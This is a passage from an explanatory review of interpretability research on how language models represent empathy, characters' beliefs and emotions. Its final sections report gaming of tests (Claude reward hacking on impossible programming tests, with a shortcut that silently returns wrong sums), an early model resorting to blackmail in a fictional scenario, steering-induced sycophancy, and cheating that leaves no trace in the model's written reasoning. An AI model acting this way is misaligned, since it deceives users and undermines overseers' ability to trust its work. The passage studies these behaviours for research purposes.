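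Bolukbasi and colleagues then gave people sets of ten sentences without saying how they had chosen each set. Two people read each set, and both found a pattern in 80% of the sets from neurons and 82% of the sets from random directions, but in only 14% of the sets of randomly chosen sentences. In this model, similar sentences have similar activations, so the sentences at the far end of almost any direction tend to have something in common. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets.

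This advice applies to *M-AIDE* (Mirnateghi, Tahir and colleagues, 2025), which used an automated system to find and label features related to empathy in a model's activations. On therapeutic dialogues, it found mostly low-level features in early layers and distinct empathy features in deeper ones. Therapy transcripts are full of sympathetic language, so a feature that looks like empathy there might respond to something else in other text, such as customer complaints. The labels also describe only when a feature is active, not whether it affects the model's replies.

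Interventions can create illusions too, as Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*. Suppose that an activation has two numbers. The first is 1 after "My dog died" and −1 after "My dog barked", but no later layer uses it. The second could make the model offer condolences, but it is 0 after both sentences. Now take the direction halfway between the two, *v* = (1, 1)/√2, and swap the value along it from the "died" run into the "barked" run:

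(−1, 0) + √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (0, 1)

The second number changes from 0 to 1 and the model offers condolences. The swap has activated a pathway that the model uses for neither sentence, which makes it look as if *v* carries the news of the death. Makelov and colleagues found real examples of this in directions that researchers had optimised to change the output. A mean-difference direction is less vulnerable to this error because it contains little of any component that doesn't differ between the two groups.

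Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the definition is too broad, because it would also count intuitive and desirable explanations as illusions. They attribute the real examples to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. Makelov and colleagues don't reject such swaps altogether, but ask for more evidence that the model normally uses the direction.

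*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a neuroscience study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations. Standard analyses found brain regions that seemed to respond to social emotions. The paper reports that probes and even causal analyses can likewise produce plausible explanations of untrained neural networks with random weights.

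Cadile's baseline for empathy probes used random directions in trained models. Another useful control would be to find the mean-difference direction in an untrained copy of Phi-3, using the same 50 pairs of texts. Even an untrained network gives different words different activations, so its probe might also separate the texts well. If its AUROC were close to 1, the trained model's perfect score would be no evidence that Phi-3 had learned to represent empathy.

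## How models keep track of what characters believe

Beliefs are easier to study inside a model than empathy, because a question about a belief has a correct answer. A researcher can change one detail of a story, work out how the answer should change, and check whether copying an activation from the model's run on one version into its run on the other changes the answer as predicted. This has let researchers propose a step-by-step procedure that some models follow. It is unclear whether the procedure is specific to minds, since much of it would be just as useful for keeping track of photographs or lists.

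### Probes for what a character believes

In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) began with probes. In one of their stories, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in only one of the story's two versions. After each version, the researchers added a statement about the milk and labelled both whether it was true and whether Noor would believe it.

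| Noor sees the swap | Statement | True | Noor believes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | The pitcher contains almond milk | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | The pitcher contains oat milk | No | No |
| No | The pitcher contains almond milk | Yes | No |
| No | The pitcher contains oat milk | No | Yes |

They ran the texts through Mistral-7B, a small open model, and trained a separate probe on each of its attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. Each layer has dozens of these heads. Probes on many heads could predict whether the statement was true. Most did no better than chance at predicting whether Noor believed it, but probes on a group of heads in the middle layers were over 80% accurate.

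This result is harder to explain by surface cues than the empathy probe results were. Knowing only whether Noor saw the swap, or only which milk the statement names, gives a fifty-fifty chance of guessing the last column of the table. A linear probe can't get the answer by adding separate traces of the two facts, so the model must have combined them already.

Yet when the character didn't know about the change, Mistral chose the right one of two answers only 33% of the time, which is worse than guessing. When the character knew, it was right 95% of the time. Zhu and colleagues then steered the model along the directions their probes had found. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

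| Change to the activations | Character knows | Character doesn't know | Both versions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 33 | 31 |
| Add a random direction | 97 | 33 | 32 |
| Add "the character believes it" | 96 | 30 | 29 |
| Subtract "it is true" | 84 | 49 | 41 |
| Add "the character believes it and it is false" | 85 | 66 | 58 |

Adding the direction for the character's belief had almost no effect, although a probe could decode the belief from it. The direction that did have an effect came from a probe trained to sort statements into all four rows of Noor's table at once.

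Steering could have raised the false-belief score just by making the model more willing to contradict reality. A model that ignored whether Noor saw the swap would give the same mix of answers to both versions, so its true-belief and false-belief scores would add up to 100. Mistral's added up to 128 before steering and 151 afterwards, so it became better at telling the versions apart. On a harder task, in which the model had to infer a belief from what the character did, steering along the same direction raised the false-belief score from 22% to 44% but lowered the true-belief score from 91% to 61%. The total fell from 113 to 105, so the model had mostly exchanged one kind of error for another.

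Van Duijn and colleagues add that irrelevant changes to the prompt shift what probes decode about a character's belief, while what they decode about the true state of affairs stays fairly stable. The fragility that altered stories reveal in models' answers therefore also appears in their activations.

### Ordering IDs and lookbacks

Probes can show that a belief is decodable, but not how a model gets from the story to its answer. In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) set out to find the whole procedure used by Llama-3-70B, an 80-layer model. Their stories all follow the same pattern as this one: Bob and Carla are working in a busy restaurant. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model has to say what Bob or Carla believes the cup contains, and should answer "unknown" if that character has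 no way of knowing.

The procedure depends on how attention heads choose where to get information. At each token, a head computes a query *q* from the current activation, and a key *k* and a value *v* from the activation at every token so far. It then gives token *s* a weight that grows with the match between its key and the query:

*a*<sub>s</sub> ∝ exp(*q* · *k*<sub>s</sub> / √*n*)

Here *n* is the number of entries in *q*. The head adds the values in proportion to these weights. Suppose *q* = (0, 2), the key at "beer" is (2, 0) and the key at "coffee" is (0, 2). The products are 0 and 4, and after dividing by √2 and applying the exponential, "coffee" gets about 94% of the weight. Nearly all the information the head brings forward therefore comes from the "coffee" token.

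Prakash and colleagues found that the model repeatedly uses this matching in a pattern they call a lookback. The model copies a piece of identifying information to two places. One copy, the address, sits beside information the model may need later, called the payload. The other copy, the pointer, sits at the later token where the payload is needed. An attention head at that token matches the pointer to the address and copies the payload to that token. This is useful when the question comes after the story, because the model has to process the story before it reaches the question.

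For the question "What does Carla believe the cup contains?", the procedure runs as follows.

1. The model gives every character, container and drink an ordering ID, which marks it as the first or second of its kind in the story. Bob, the bottle and beer are first, while Carla, the cup and coffee are second.
2. It copies the IDs of each character and container to the token for the drink. The activation at "coffee" now holds "second character, second container" next to the drink's own ID, "second drink".
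3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, the model copies their IDs to the last token of the prompt.
4. In the binding lookback, heads at the last token match those IDs to the ones stored at "coffee" and bring back "second drink".
5. In the answer lookback, "second drink" becomes the new pointer. Heads match it to the "coffee" token again and this time bring back the word itself.

Ordering IDs take up only a small part of the activation and don't depend on the words, so the second character has the same ID whether the name is "Carla" or "David". The researchers located each stage by swapping activations between pairs of stories, one layer at a time.

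| Layers | Tokens | What the activations carry |
|---|---|---|
| 20–34 | Characters and containers in the story | Their ordering IDs |
| 33–38 | Drinks in the story | The IDs of the character and container, and the drink's own ID |
| 34–52 | Last token of the prompt | The ID of the correct drink |
| After 56 | Last token of the prompt | The word for the correct drink |

### A swap that produces a third answer

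By step 4, the binding lookback has reached the "coffee" token, where it appears to fetch an ordering ID. This seems roundabout, because it could have fetched the word directly. The best evidence for the ordering ID is an interchange intervention with a surprising result.

In the original story, Bob fills the bottle with beer and Carla fills the cup with coffee, so the correct answer about Carla's cup is coffee. In the second story, Carla goes first and fills the cup with tea, then Bob fills the bottle with another drink, so the correct answer to the same question is tea. The researchers ran the model on the original story again, but replaced the activation at the last token with the one from the second story. The expected answer depends on what information that activation carries.

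| If the activation carries | The answer should be |
|---|---|
| Nothing that decides between the drinks | Coffee |
| The word for the answer | Tea |
| The ID "first drink" | Beer |

With swaps after layer 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 pairs of stories tested. With swaps between layers 34 and 52, it consistently answered "beer". Beer is the wrong answer to the original question and isn't the answer in the second story, so the swap can't have copied it over. The swap had carried over an instruction to use the first drink, which the model applied to the story it was reading. An ordinary swap that turned "coffee" into "tea" would have been much weaker evidence, because almost any account of what the activation carries would predict it.

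Because the original story contains only two drinks, a swap that only damaged the model's representation of "coffee" might also leave "beer" as the most likely answer. Another experiment makes this explanation unlikely. The researchers swapped the activations at the characters and containers, which should change the address and the pointer together and leave the answer the same. The answer changed to the other drink only when they also held the activations at the drinks fixed, so that the pointer changed but the address didn't. Random damage wouldn't produce this pattern. A story with three drinks would still be a better test, since "the first drink" and "the other drink" would then be different answers.

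A third experiment tested the address, using two stories that differed only in whether the sentence about Carla came first. The researchers replaced the activations at "beer" and "coffee" in the original story with the activations at the same words in the reordered one. Each drink kept its own word but received the other's ordering information. Between layers 33 and 38, this changed the model's answer from coffee to beer, as expected if the model finds the drink by its IDs.

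The interpretability illusion that Makelov and colleagues described isn't a good explanation for these results. Prakash and colleagues trained a mask to select the few directions needed for each effect, but the swaps also worked with whole activations.

### When one character can see the other

So far, neither character has known what the other was doing. If the story adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions, the correct answer to what Bob believes is in the cup changes from "unknown" to "coffee". The model seems to handle this change with a third lookback, the visibility lookback.

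The researchers copied activations from a story in which Bob can see Carla into one in which he can't. Between layers 10 and 23, replacing the activations at the sentence about who can see whom changed the model's answer from "unknown" to "coffee". Replacing the activations at the question and answer had this effect only after layer 31. Between layers 24 and 31, only replacing both sets together changed the answer.

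A lookback would produce this gap. By layer 24, the model has made two copies of a "visibility ID", one at the sentence about seeing and one at the question, and changing only one of them breaks the match. After layer 31, the model has already brought the payload forward, so changing the question tokens alone is enough.

The contents of this payload are uncertain. Prakash and colleagues think it is probably Carla's ordering ID, which would let the model look up what she did and add it to what Bob knows. They found some support for this by blocking attention from the sentence about seeing to earlier parts of the story, but acknowledge that they can't confirm it using stories with only two characters.

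### How far the lookback result extends

Llama-3-70B answered 95.2% of the questions correctly when the story didn't say who could see whom, and 92.3% when it did. The researchers tested 15 models and chose the three that scored above 80% in both conditions. They left out Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, which scored 72.2% and 31.0%. They also ran the interventions only on items that the model had answered correctly. This is sensible for studying how a model succeeds, but it means the lookbacks don't yet explain its mistakes. The same tools could show whether a model that answers incorrectly about Carla's cup has attached the wrong ID to it or has looked in the wrong place.

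Swapping whole activations gave the same pattern of results in the other two models, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and the much larger Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct. The researchers didn't repeat the tests on the smaller parts of the activation in these models.

Prakash and colleagues also tested Llama-3-70B on BigToM, which includes Noor's story. The pointer for the answer lookback appeared between layers 33 and 51, and the answer itself after layer 59, both close to the earlier results. However, the model encoded the information along quite different directions than in the restaurant stories. They call this evidence preliminary because BigToM's stories aren't regular enough for all the experiments. The model may run the same procedure in both cases, but a monitor built from the restaurant directions would probably fail on Noor's story.

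The restaurant stories also test less about belief than the name suggests. The prompt states that characters form beliefs only about what they do or can observe, so the model doesn't have to supply this principle. Bob and Carla fill their own containers and no one changes the contents afterwards, so each character has either a true belief about what a container holds or no belief about it. A model could therefore answer correctly what Carla believes is in the cup just by tracking who filled it. The beer result is strong evidence about how the model finds an answer, but it would fit equally well in an account of how the model tracks who did what.

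Earlier research that Prakash and colleagues build on supports this more general reading. It found ordering IDs and similar labels in models that were matching objects to their properties, a task that doesn't involve beliefs.

### False beliefs and false photographs

Reasoning about an outdated photograph is much like reasoning about an outdated belief, except that no mind is involved. Psychologists have compared the two since 1990. In brain scans, the right temporoparietal junction responds more to stories about false beliefs than to stories about false photographs. Many neuroscientists take this as evidence that the brain has machinery specifically for reasoning about minds, although this interpretation is disputed.

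*A Mechanistic Investigation of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Sahin, 2026), an undergraduate thesis at Dartmouth College, compared stories about characters' beliefs with stories about photographs in Qwen2.5-14B. The same attention heads in the middle layers mattered for both, even though the photograph stories don't require taking anyone's perspective. A later paper by Sahin and colleagues is stronger because it adds a task in computer code, uses directions taken from one task to steer the model on another, and repeats part of the analysis in Google's Gemma-2-27B.

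In one story, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives on, and the owner then moves it to Juniper Lane. The question is where Alice would go to find it. In the photograph version, someone photographs the truck before it moves, and the question is which street the picture shows. In the code version, `b = a.copy()` makes a separate copy of the list `a` that keeps its old contents when `a` changes, just as Alice's belief stays the same when the truck moves. The command `b = a` only gives the same list another name, so `b` changes along with `a`.

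The researchers replaced the output of each of Qwen's 1,920 attention heads, one at a time, and measured how far the answer shifted. Some pairs of prompts differed in whether the belief, photograph or list was out of date, but had the same correct answer. Others differed only in the answer. The heads that responded to whether the item was out of date were mostly in layers 29 to 35, and those that retrieved the answer were in layers 36 to 46. When prompts differed in both ways, the sum of the two sets of effects predicted the effects across all heads with a correlation of 0.98.

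The effects of the out-of-date heads had a correlation of 0.76 between beliefs and photographs, 0.85 between photographs and code, and 0.87 between beliefs and code. By this measure, the model handled Alice's belief more like a copied list in code than like a photograph.

Similar profiles could still hide different signals, so Sahin and colleagues also steered 22 of these heads. They measured how much this changed the wrong location's lead over the right one in logits, the raw scores that a model gives to possible next tokens. On belief stories, a direction taken from other belief stories changed the lead by 20.9 logits, one from photographs by 23.2, and one from code by 15.6. Giving each head another head's direction had almost no effect.

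The transfer was less complete the other way. On photographs, the belief direction had 68% of the effect of the photograph direction, and the code direction had 23%. On code, the belief and photograph directions had 36% and 39% of the effect of the code direction. The tasks therefore share a signal, but each also seems to have a task-specific part.

The heads might simply be tracking word order. In all the stories, the outdated location is mentioned before the current one, so a head that favoured the earlier location would appear to detect a false belief. The code task separates the two explanations because researchers can add filler and move the relevant item without changing whether the list is a copy. When they matched the position of the correct answer exactly, the heads' effects were between 89% and 99% as large as before.

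### What the shared signal leaves open

Sahin and colleagues also tested whether the out-of-date signal affects where the retrieval heads attend. They computed the average difference between activations for false-belief and true-belief stories after layer 41, then subtracted four times this difference from the activations for false-belief stories. The retrieval heads then attended more to the truck's current location than to its old one. Adding the difference to the activations for true-belief stories shifted the heads' attention to the old location.

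The answers changed less than the attention did. On true-belief stories, accuracy fell from 92.9% to 64.4%, while a random direction of the same size lowered it to 85.8%. On false-belief stories, it fell only from 96.9% to 94.2%, about the same as with a random direction. The signal influences where the heads attend, but the model evidently has other ways of arriving at the outdated location. Adding the difference also lowered the average probability of the correct answer from 0.90 to 0.63 on plain questions about where something was, in stories without any beliefs.

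These findings are consistent with the lookbacks, which Prakash and colleagues also found in Qwen2.5-14B. Sahin and colleagues suggest that the out-of-date signal may determine whether the model needs the old value or the current one, and that a lookback then retrieves that value. No experiment has yet linked the signal to the lookbacks.

The model may still do some reasoning specific to minds. Sahin and colleagues swapped single heads only at the last token, after the model had read the whole story. By then, it may already have inferred that Alice didn't see the truck move and what this means for her belief. The photograph stories don't require this step, because they state when the picture was taken. If the model has a mechanism for tracking perspectives, it could well operate earlier and feed its result into a signal that the model also uses for photographs and lists. Sahin and colleagues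 accept that they haven't ruled out mechanisms specific to belief, and their three story templates don't include nested beliefs or characters who receive several pieces of news.

The results do rule out the crudest form of memorisation, because a model that had only learned how Sally-and-Anne stories end would not be expected to use the same heads for a Python list. In Gemma, the belief and photograph heads also overlapped and the additive pattern was just as close (a correlation of 0.99), but the researchers didn't repeat the steering there.

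### Looking for a theory-of-mind network

Neuroscientists often find the brain regions involved in an ability by comparing activity during two closely matched tasks, only one of which requires that ability. Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) applied this method, called functional localisation, to language models in *On Emergent Social World Models*. They wanted to know whether models use the same internal parts for theory of mind and for pragmatics, which is understanding what a speaker means beyond the literal words, as with irony or a hint.

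They began with behavioural tests of 48 open models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Models that did well on theory of mind also tended to do well on pragmatics, with a correlation of 0.68. This alone is weak evidence that the two abilities rely on shared parts of a model, because good models tend to be good at many things. However, after controlling for size and training, they found that a model's theory-of-mind score predicted its pragmatics score better than two general language benchmarks did. Those benchmarks covered grammar and simple inference between sentences, so general reasoning skill could still explain the link.

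For the localisation, GPT-5 wrote new items modelled on four sets of stories from brain-imaging studies. The first set contrasted mental states such as false beliefs with cases such as an outdated bus timetable. The second was about what a speaker meant, and the third was about the intentions behind morally significant acts. The fourth used economic games. In one item based on these games, Nora means to offer Ben half of 20 euros, but a glitch turns her offer into 1 euro and Ben rejects it. The target question is what Ben believes about Nora, and the control question is how much money he now has.

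For each number in each layer's output, which they call a unit, the researchers compared its average on the target items, *m*<sub>T</sub>, with its average on the control items, *m*<sub>C</sub>:

*t* = (*m*<sub>T</sub> − *m*<sub>C</sub>) / √(*v*<sub>T</sub>/*n*<sub>T</sub> + *v*<sub>C</sub>/*n*<sub>C</sub>)

The *v* terms are the variances within each group and the *n* terms are the numbers of items. A unit with a large *t*, positive or negative, distinguishes the two kinds of item reliably. The researchers selected up to 1% of a model's units in this way, set them to zero and tested the model again. As a control, they did the same with an equal number of units whose *t* was close to zero. They ran these tests in 20 models, with eight selections of units based on the four sets of stories.

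Removing the theory-of-mind units lowered scores on both theory of mind and pragmatics more than removing the control units did, averaged over models and selections. Tsvilodub and colleagues consider this suggestive evidence that the two abilities share parts. But the difference from the control was small. On the scale of their statistical model, removing the theory-of-mind units lowered theory-of-mind performance by 0.25, only 0.06 more than the control, and pragmatics performance by 0.30, only 0.07 more. Removing the control units therefore did roughly three-quarters as much damage, perhaps because setting activations to zero can push a model into states it never normally enters.

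The damage also did not prove specific to social reasoning. Performance on the general language benchmarks didn't fall reliably, but the estimates were too uncertain for the researchers to confirm their prediction that pragmatics would suffer more than language in general. Removing the units found with the belief stories and the games harmed entity tracking, the ability to remember what is where as a text goes on, about as much as it harmed theory of mind. The effect on analogies was less consistent.

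The results also depended heavily on which stories or games the researchers used to find the units. Only disabling the units found with the belief stories and the games clearly did more damage than disabling the control units. Disabling those found with stories about communicative intentions did not, although these stories should have been the most relevant to pragmatics. Tsvilodub and colleagues call this puzzling.

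The controls for the belief stories included outdated timetables, which need the same check against reality as an outdated belief. If the comparison had cancelled out this shared machinery and left only units specific to minds, removing those units shouldn't have harmed entity tracking, which is a task about objects. It did, so the units may include general machinery that the belief items happened to use more heavily, or the method may be too coarse to separate it from what is specific to minds. The researchers recommend swapping activations to get a more precise answer.

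### Changing a few parameters

In *How large language models encode theory-of-mind* (*npj Artificial Intelligence*, 2025), Zhaozhuo Xu, Denghui Zhang and colleagues looked for theory of mind in a model's parameters, the numbers that are set in training and stay the same for every input. They developed a method for finding the parameters to which theory-of-mind performance is most sensitive. Changing as little as 0.001% of parameters significantly lowered that performance, according to the abstract reprinted in Neuroscience News' *AI Models Form Theory-of-Mind Beliefs*.

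The article calls these parameters a "small, specialized" subset for theory-of-mind reasoning. The abstract doesn't support the word "specialized", because the same change also impaired the models' general language understanding and their contextual localisation (roughly, finding the relevant place in a text). The conclusion of *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, lists both effects alongside the one on theory of mind.

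The researchers' own explanation is also a general one. They link the sensitive parameters to the way a model represents word positions, especially in models with rotary position embedding. This method rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on its token's position. For a query and key of two numbers each, at positions *i* and *j*, the match becomes

*q* · *k* = ‖*q*‖ ‖*k*‖ cos(*φ* + (*i* − *j*)*θ*)

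where *φ* is the angle between them before the rotation and *θ* is the amount of rotation per token. Real heads use many such pairs, with different values of *θ*. Xu and colleagues found that altering the sensitive parameters changes the angle between queries and keys, and so changes where the model attends. In a press release from Stevens Institute of Technology, Zhang describes the models as using patterns for tracking positions and relationships between words to form internal "beliefs".

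This would help explain why such a small change does so much harm. A lookback works only if a query at the question matches the right key in the story, so disturbing that match could make the model retrieve the wrong drink. The same disturbance would equally affect a question about which drink Carla poured. To show that the parameters are specialised for tracking beliefs, researchers would need to find a change that lowers scores on what Carla believes but leaves the model able to say what she did.

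## Emotion representations and the claim of functional emotions

Emotions can't be checked against correct answers, as the beliefs in Carla's story can. Sofroniew and colleagues therefore investigated whether a model's internal representations of emotion concepts affect its behaviour, even in work like programming, where nobody has asked about feelings. They found this effect in Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the leading models at the time. Other researchers have since disputed whether "functional emotions" is a good name for the result.

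### Making an emotion vector

Sofroniew and colleagues began with 171 words for emotions, from "afraid" to "worthless". Claude then wrote 205,200 short stories, 12 for each word on each of 100 topics, such as a student learning that a scholarship application has failed. The instructions banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey the emotion through actions, bodily sensations, dialogue and circumstances. Because every emotion appeared with the same 100 topics, differences in subject matter should mostly cancel out.

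The researchers ran the stories through Claude and averaged the activations from the 50th token onward, by which point the emotion should be apparent. With *m*<sub>e</sub> for the average over the 1,200 stories about emotion *e*, the emotion vector is

*v*<sub>e</sub> = *m*<sub>e</sub> − (1/171) Σ<sub>k</sub> *m*<sub>k</sub>

This is the same kind of mean difference that Cadile and Jisun used for empathy, except that it compares one emotion with the average of all the emotions. Subtracting that average removes anything the stories all share, such as being fiction.

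Some features unrelated to emotion still affected the vectors. To remove them, the researchers ran Claude on unemotional dialogues about code, factual questions and similar subjects. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. A direction along which unemotional texts differ a great deal is unlikely to be specific to emotion. The researchers took the top directions *u*<sub>1</sub>, *u*<sub>2</sub> and so on, enough to account for half the variance, and subtracted whatever part of each emotion vector lay along them:

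*v*′<sub>e</sub> = *v*<sub>e</sub> − Σ<sub>i</sub> (*v*<sub>e</sub> · *u*<sub>i</sub>)*u*<sub>i</sub>

If an emotion vector were (3, 2) and the unemotional texts varied mostly along (0, 1), the cleaned vector would be (3, 0). The main findings also held with the uncleaned vectors.

The cleaning can't remove every confound. Claude wrote the stories, so the vectors describe emotion as Claude depicts it in fiction, as Hollowell (2026) notes in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*. Stories about desperation also usually involve someone with few options left, and averaging over more of them doesn't separate desperation from having few options.

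### Changing only the dose

A vector built from stories might respond only to emotional vocabulary. To check this, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote messages in which a user reports taking Tylenol (paracetamol) for back pain, and varied only the dose, from safe to life-threatening. At the last token before Claude's reply, activation along the "afraid" vector rose with the dose, and activation along the "calm" vector fell.

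In another version, the user feels great, reports that the pain has gone and asks for help getting more. The researchers compared doses of 1,000 mg and 8,000 mg. Early layers showed no clear difference, but in later layers the "terrified" vector was more active for the larger dose, even while Claude was still reading the user's cheerful message. The user isn't frightened, so the vector can't just reflect the feeling the user expresses. Claude must have combined the dose with the name of the drug and what it knows about overdoses.

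The test rules out simple keyword matching. It doesn't show that the vector represents fear and not danger, because a larger dose increases both.

### Valence and arousal

Sofroniew and colleagues applied principal component analysis to the 171 emotion vectors. The first component ran from panic and fear to joy and optimism. The second separated serene and reflective states from angry and playful ones. These components resemble valence (how pleasant an emotion is) and arousal (how intense it is), the two main dimensions psychologists use to describe emotions. For the 45 emotions that people had also rated in a 1977 study, the first component had a correlation of 0.81 with the valence ratings, and the second had a correlation of 0.66 with the arousal ratings.

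The researchers don't consider this match surprising and treat it as a sanity check on the vectors. People's writing already reflects how emotions resemble one another, and the researchers expected that a much simpler program, given the same stories or even just the emotion words, might reveal a similar structure.

Hollowell tested this expectation in the base version of Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google. Before the first layer, each token has a fixed list of numbers that doesn't depend on the surrounding text. Vectors built from these lists alone had a correlation of 0.48 with human valence ratings and 0.18 with arousal ratings. About two-thirds of the way through the model, the correlations were 0.72 and 0.67. The layers therefore add to this structure, especially for arousal, but much of it is present before the first layer.

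Hollowell mainly aimed to repeat the original analysis as closely as possible, using the same emotion words and 205,200 new stories from Claude Sonnet 4.5. The first component accounted for 26.7% of the variance, compared with about 27% in Claude, and similar emotions again formed recognisable families. The valence result was stable across layers and with smaller sets of emotions. Arousal matched a single component only in later layers and with the full set of 171 emotions, so Hollowell doesn't count it as replicated.

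This explains an apparent conflict with Sun and colleagues (2026), who used 27 emotions in three open chat models and found no single component that matched arousal well (the best correlation was 0.54). When Hollowell repeated the analysis in Gemma with random sets of 27 emotions, the median correlation fell to 0.43. The stories also affect the result. Hollowell cites van der Ben and colleagues (2026), whose correlations for arousal peaked at 0.17 to 0.21 with one collection of stories and 0.41 to 0.45 with another. Valence seems to be a robust feature of how language models organise emotion words, but the evidence for arousal depends on which emotions and stories researchers use.

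### Where the vectors are most active

Sofroniew and colleagues also searched a large collection of documents for the text that activated each vector most strongly, and found passages that suited each emotion. Hollowell examined the most active token for each vector across 47,274 documents. For 90 of the 171 vectors, that token was a number, a punctuation mark, a blank space or a function word such as "the". Eight of the ten vectors in the joy family peaked on the same digit, part of a placeholder that had replaced someone's name in a chat log. One of the passages that most strongly activated the "desperate" vector came from a patent for a combustion engine.

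The passages around these tokens were mostly emotional, and every vector was clearly more active on its own stories than on ordinary text. The vectors can evidently be used to find emotional passages, but not to reliably identify which word carries the emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues illustrate many of their examples with charts that colour each word of a transcript by its activation. This result is a reason for caution about those charts, though the steering experiments don't depend on them.

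### Shifting what Claude prefers

In the first of these experiments, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote 64 activities, asked Claude to choose between pairs of them, and summarised its choices with Elo scores. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping someone defraud elderly people scored 583. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated "hostile" tended to score lower (−0.74).

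The researchers then added a vector to Claude's activations while it read half of the activities, but not the other half. Adding "blissful" raised the scores of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. If these scores follow the chess rating formula, an activity that had won half its comparisons with a rival would now win about 77% with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile". Across 35 vectors, those that predicted preferences most strongly also changed them most, with a correlation of 0.85, a pattern that general damage to the model would not produce.

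The researchers steered only at the words describing the activity, so they may have changed how attractive the activity seemed without changing anything resembling a mood. They also steered strongly, using a vector half as long as a typical activation.

Later evidence complicates the idea that Claude prefers whatever activates positive emotions. In April 2026, Anthropic measured four Claude models' preferences among 3,600 tasks for the system card of Claude Mythos Preview (a system card is a developer's published report on how it tested a model). Preference correlated with arousal at 0.35 to 0.43, but with valence at −0.14 to 0.22. Preferred tasks were associated with emotions such as "ecstatic" and "alarmed". One of Mythos Preview's favourite tasks was helping an overwhelmed owner understand their old dog's abnormal blood results.

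Anthropic concludes that the models represent heightened engagement on preferred tasks, which need not be pleasant. The original set of 64 activities may have made valence seem more important than it usually is, because three of its eight categories consisted of aversive, misaligned or unsafe activities. The two studies also measured activations at different points in the prompt, so the comparison isn't exact.

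### Cheating on impossible tests

Sofroniew and colleagues next gave Claude seven programming tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass. In one, it had to write a function that adds up a list of numbers in less than a ten-thousandth of a second. Python's built-in function took about five times as long on a list of 100,000 numbers. However, the lists in the tests all happened to increase by regular steps, so a formula could give the sum almost instantly:

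sum = (*n*/2) × (first number + last number)

Claude could pass by checking that the first few numbers followed a regular pattern and then applying the formula. In one transcript it checked only the first ten, so its function would silently return the wrong sum for a list that broke the pattern later. Researchers call this kind of cheating reward hacking, because it earns a good score without doing the intended task.

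In a transcript where Claude cheated without any steering, the "desperate" vector became more active as Claude's attempts failed, and less active once the shortcut passed the tests. The researchers steered with the vector across all seven tasks to test whether it contributed to the cheating. The table shows roughly how often Claude cheated. A strength of 0.1 means that the added vector was a tenth as long as a typical activation.

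| Vector | Subtracted at strength 0.1 | Added at strength 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Desperate | 5% | 70% |
| Calm | 65% | 10% |

Adding the "calm" vector reduced cheating, and so did subtracting the "desperate" vector. Adding any large vector could make a model cheat more by disrupting it, but disruption is unlikely to explain these results. Steering with the same two vectors had similar effects on how often an early version of the model resorted to blackmail in a fictional company.

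When the researchers steered Claude away from "calm", it wrote in capitals, interrupted itself and asked whether it was supposed to cheat. When they steered it towards "desperate", it sometimes cheated just as readily but in composed, methodical prose. Someone reading such a transcript, including Claude's written reasoning, would see no sign of the state the researchers had changed.

The composed transcript shows that an internal state can influence behaviour without leaving a trace in the text, but it doesn't show how often this happens when the model isn't being steered. Sofroniew and colleagues nevertheless suggest monitoring vectors such as "desperate" while a model is in use, as an early warning that its behaviour needs closer scrutiny. They also warn that training a model not to express emotion might teach it to hide the representations without removing them.

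### The "loving" vector and sycophancy

Sofroniew and colleagues also tested whether steering with positive emotions changed how readily Claude gave in to users who pressed it to change its position or described unlikely beliefs. Adding the "happy", "loving" or "calm" vector made it more sycophantic. Subtracting any of the three made it less sycophantic but harsher, criticising users more than necessary.

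In one example, a user believed that their paintings predicted the future and was afraid to paint disasters. Without steering, Claude politely explained how people remember coincidences and forget misses, and suggested testing the belief by sealing a dated painting with a witness. Adding "loving" made it encourage the user to treat the paintings as a gift and to paint "with intention". Subtracting "loving" made it reject the belief more bluntly than usual. Subtracting "calm" made it swear at the user and demand in capitals that they see a psychiatrist immediately.

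This agrees with Ibrahim and colleagues' finding that training models to be warmer made them agree more with users' mistakes. The two studies used different models and methods, so together they are better evidence of a link between warmth and sycophancy than either is alone. But the link may not be inevitable. Steering moves a model along a direction that it learned from human writing, in which affectionate people often avoid contradicting each other. Like Ibrahim and colleagues, Sofroniew and colleagues suggest training models to disagree honestly but warmly. In a model trained this way, the "loving" vector might no longer increase sycophancy.

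### Circuits, appraisals and smaller models

The cheating experiment connects a direction to a behaviour but doesn't identify the steps between them. Wang and colleagues (2025) came closer to a mechanism for a simpler behaviour. According to Sofroniew and colleagues, Wang's team traced the individual neurons and attention heads that make a model's writing sound emotional, and changed the emotion in the text by intervening on these circuits. Sofroniew and colleagues credit that work with more mechanistic depth than their own study, which covers a wider range of behaviour, including choices that Claude makes without any emotional language.

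Tak and colleagues (2025) found that the open models they studied infer what a person in a text is feeling mainly in their middle layers. They drew on appraisal theory, in which emotions arise from how someone evaluates a situation. For example, a person who blames somebody else for a loss is more likely to feel angry, while one who thinks nobody could have prevented it is more likely to feel sad. The researchers could shift the inferred emotion in the expected direction by altering the models' representations of such appraisals. This suggests that at least some of a model's emotion representations depend on its assessment of the situation, as they seem to in the Tylenol test.

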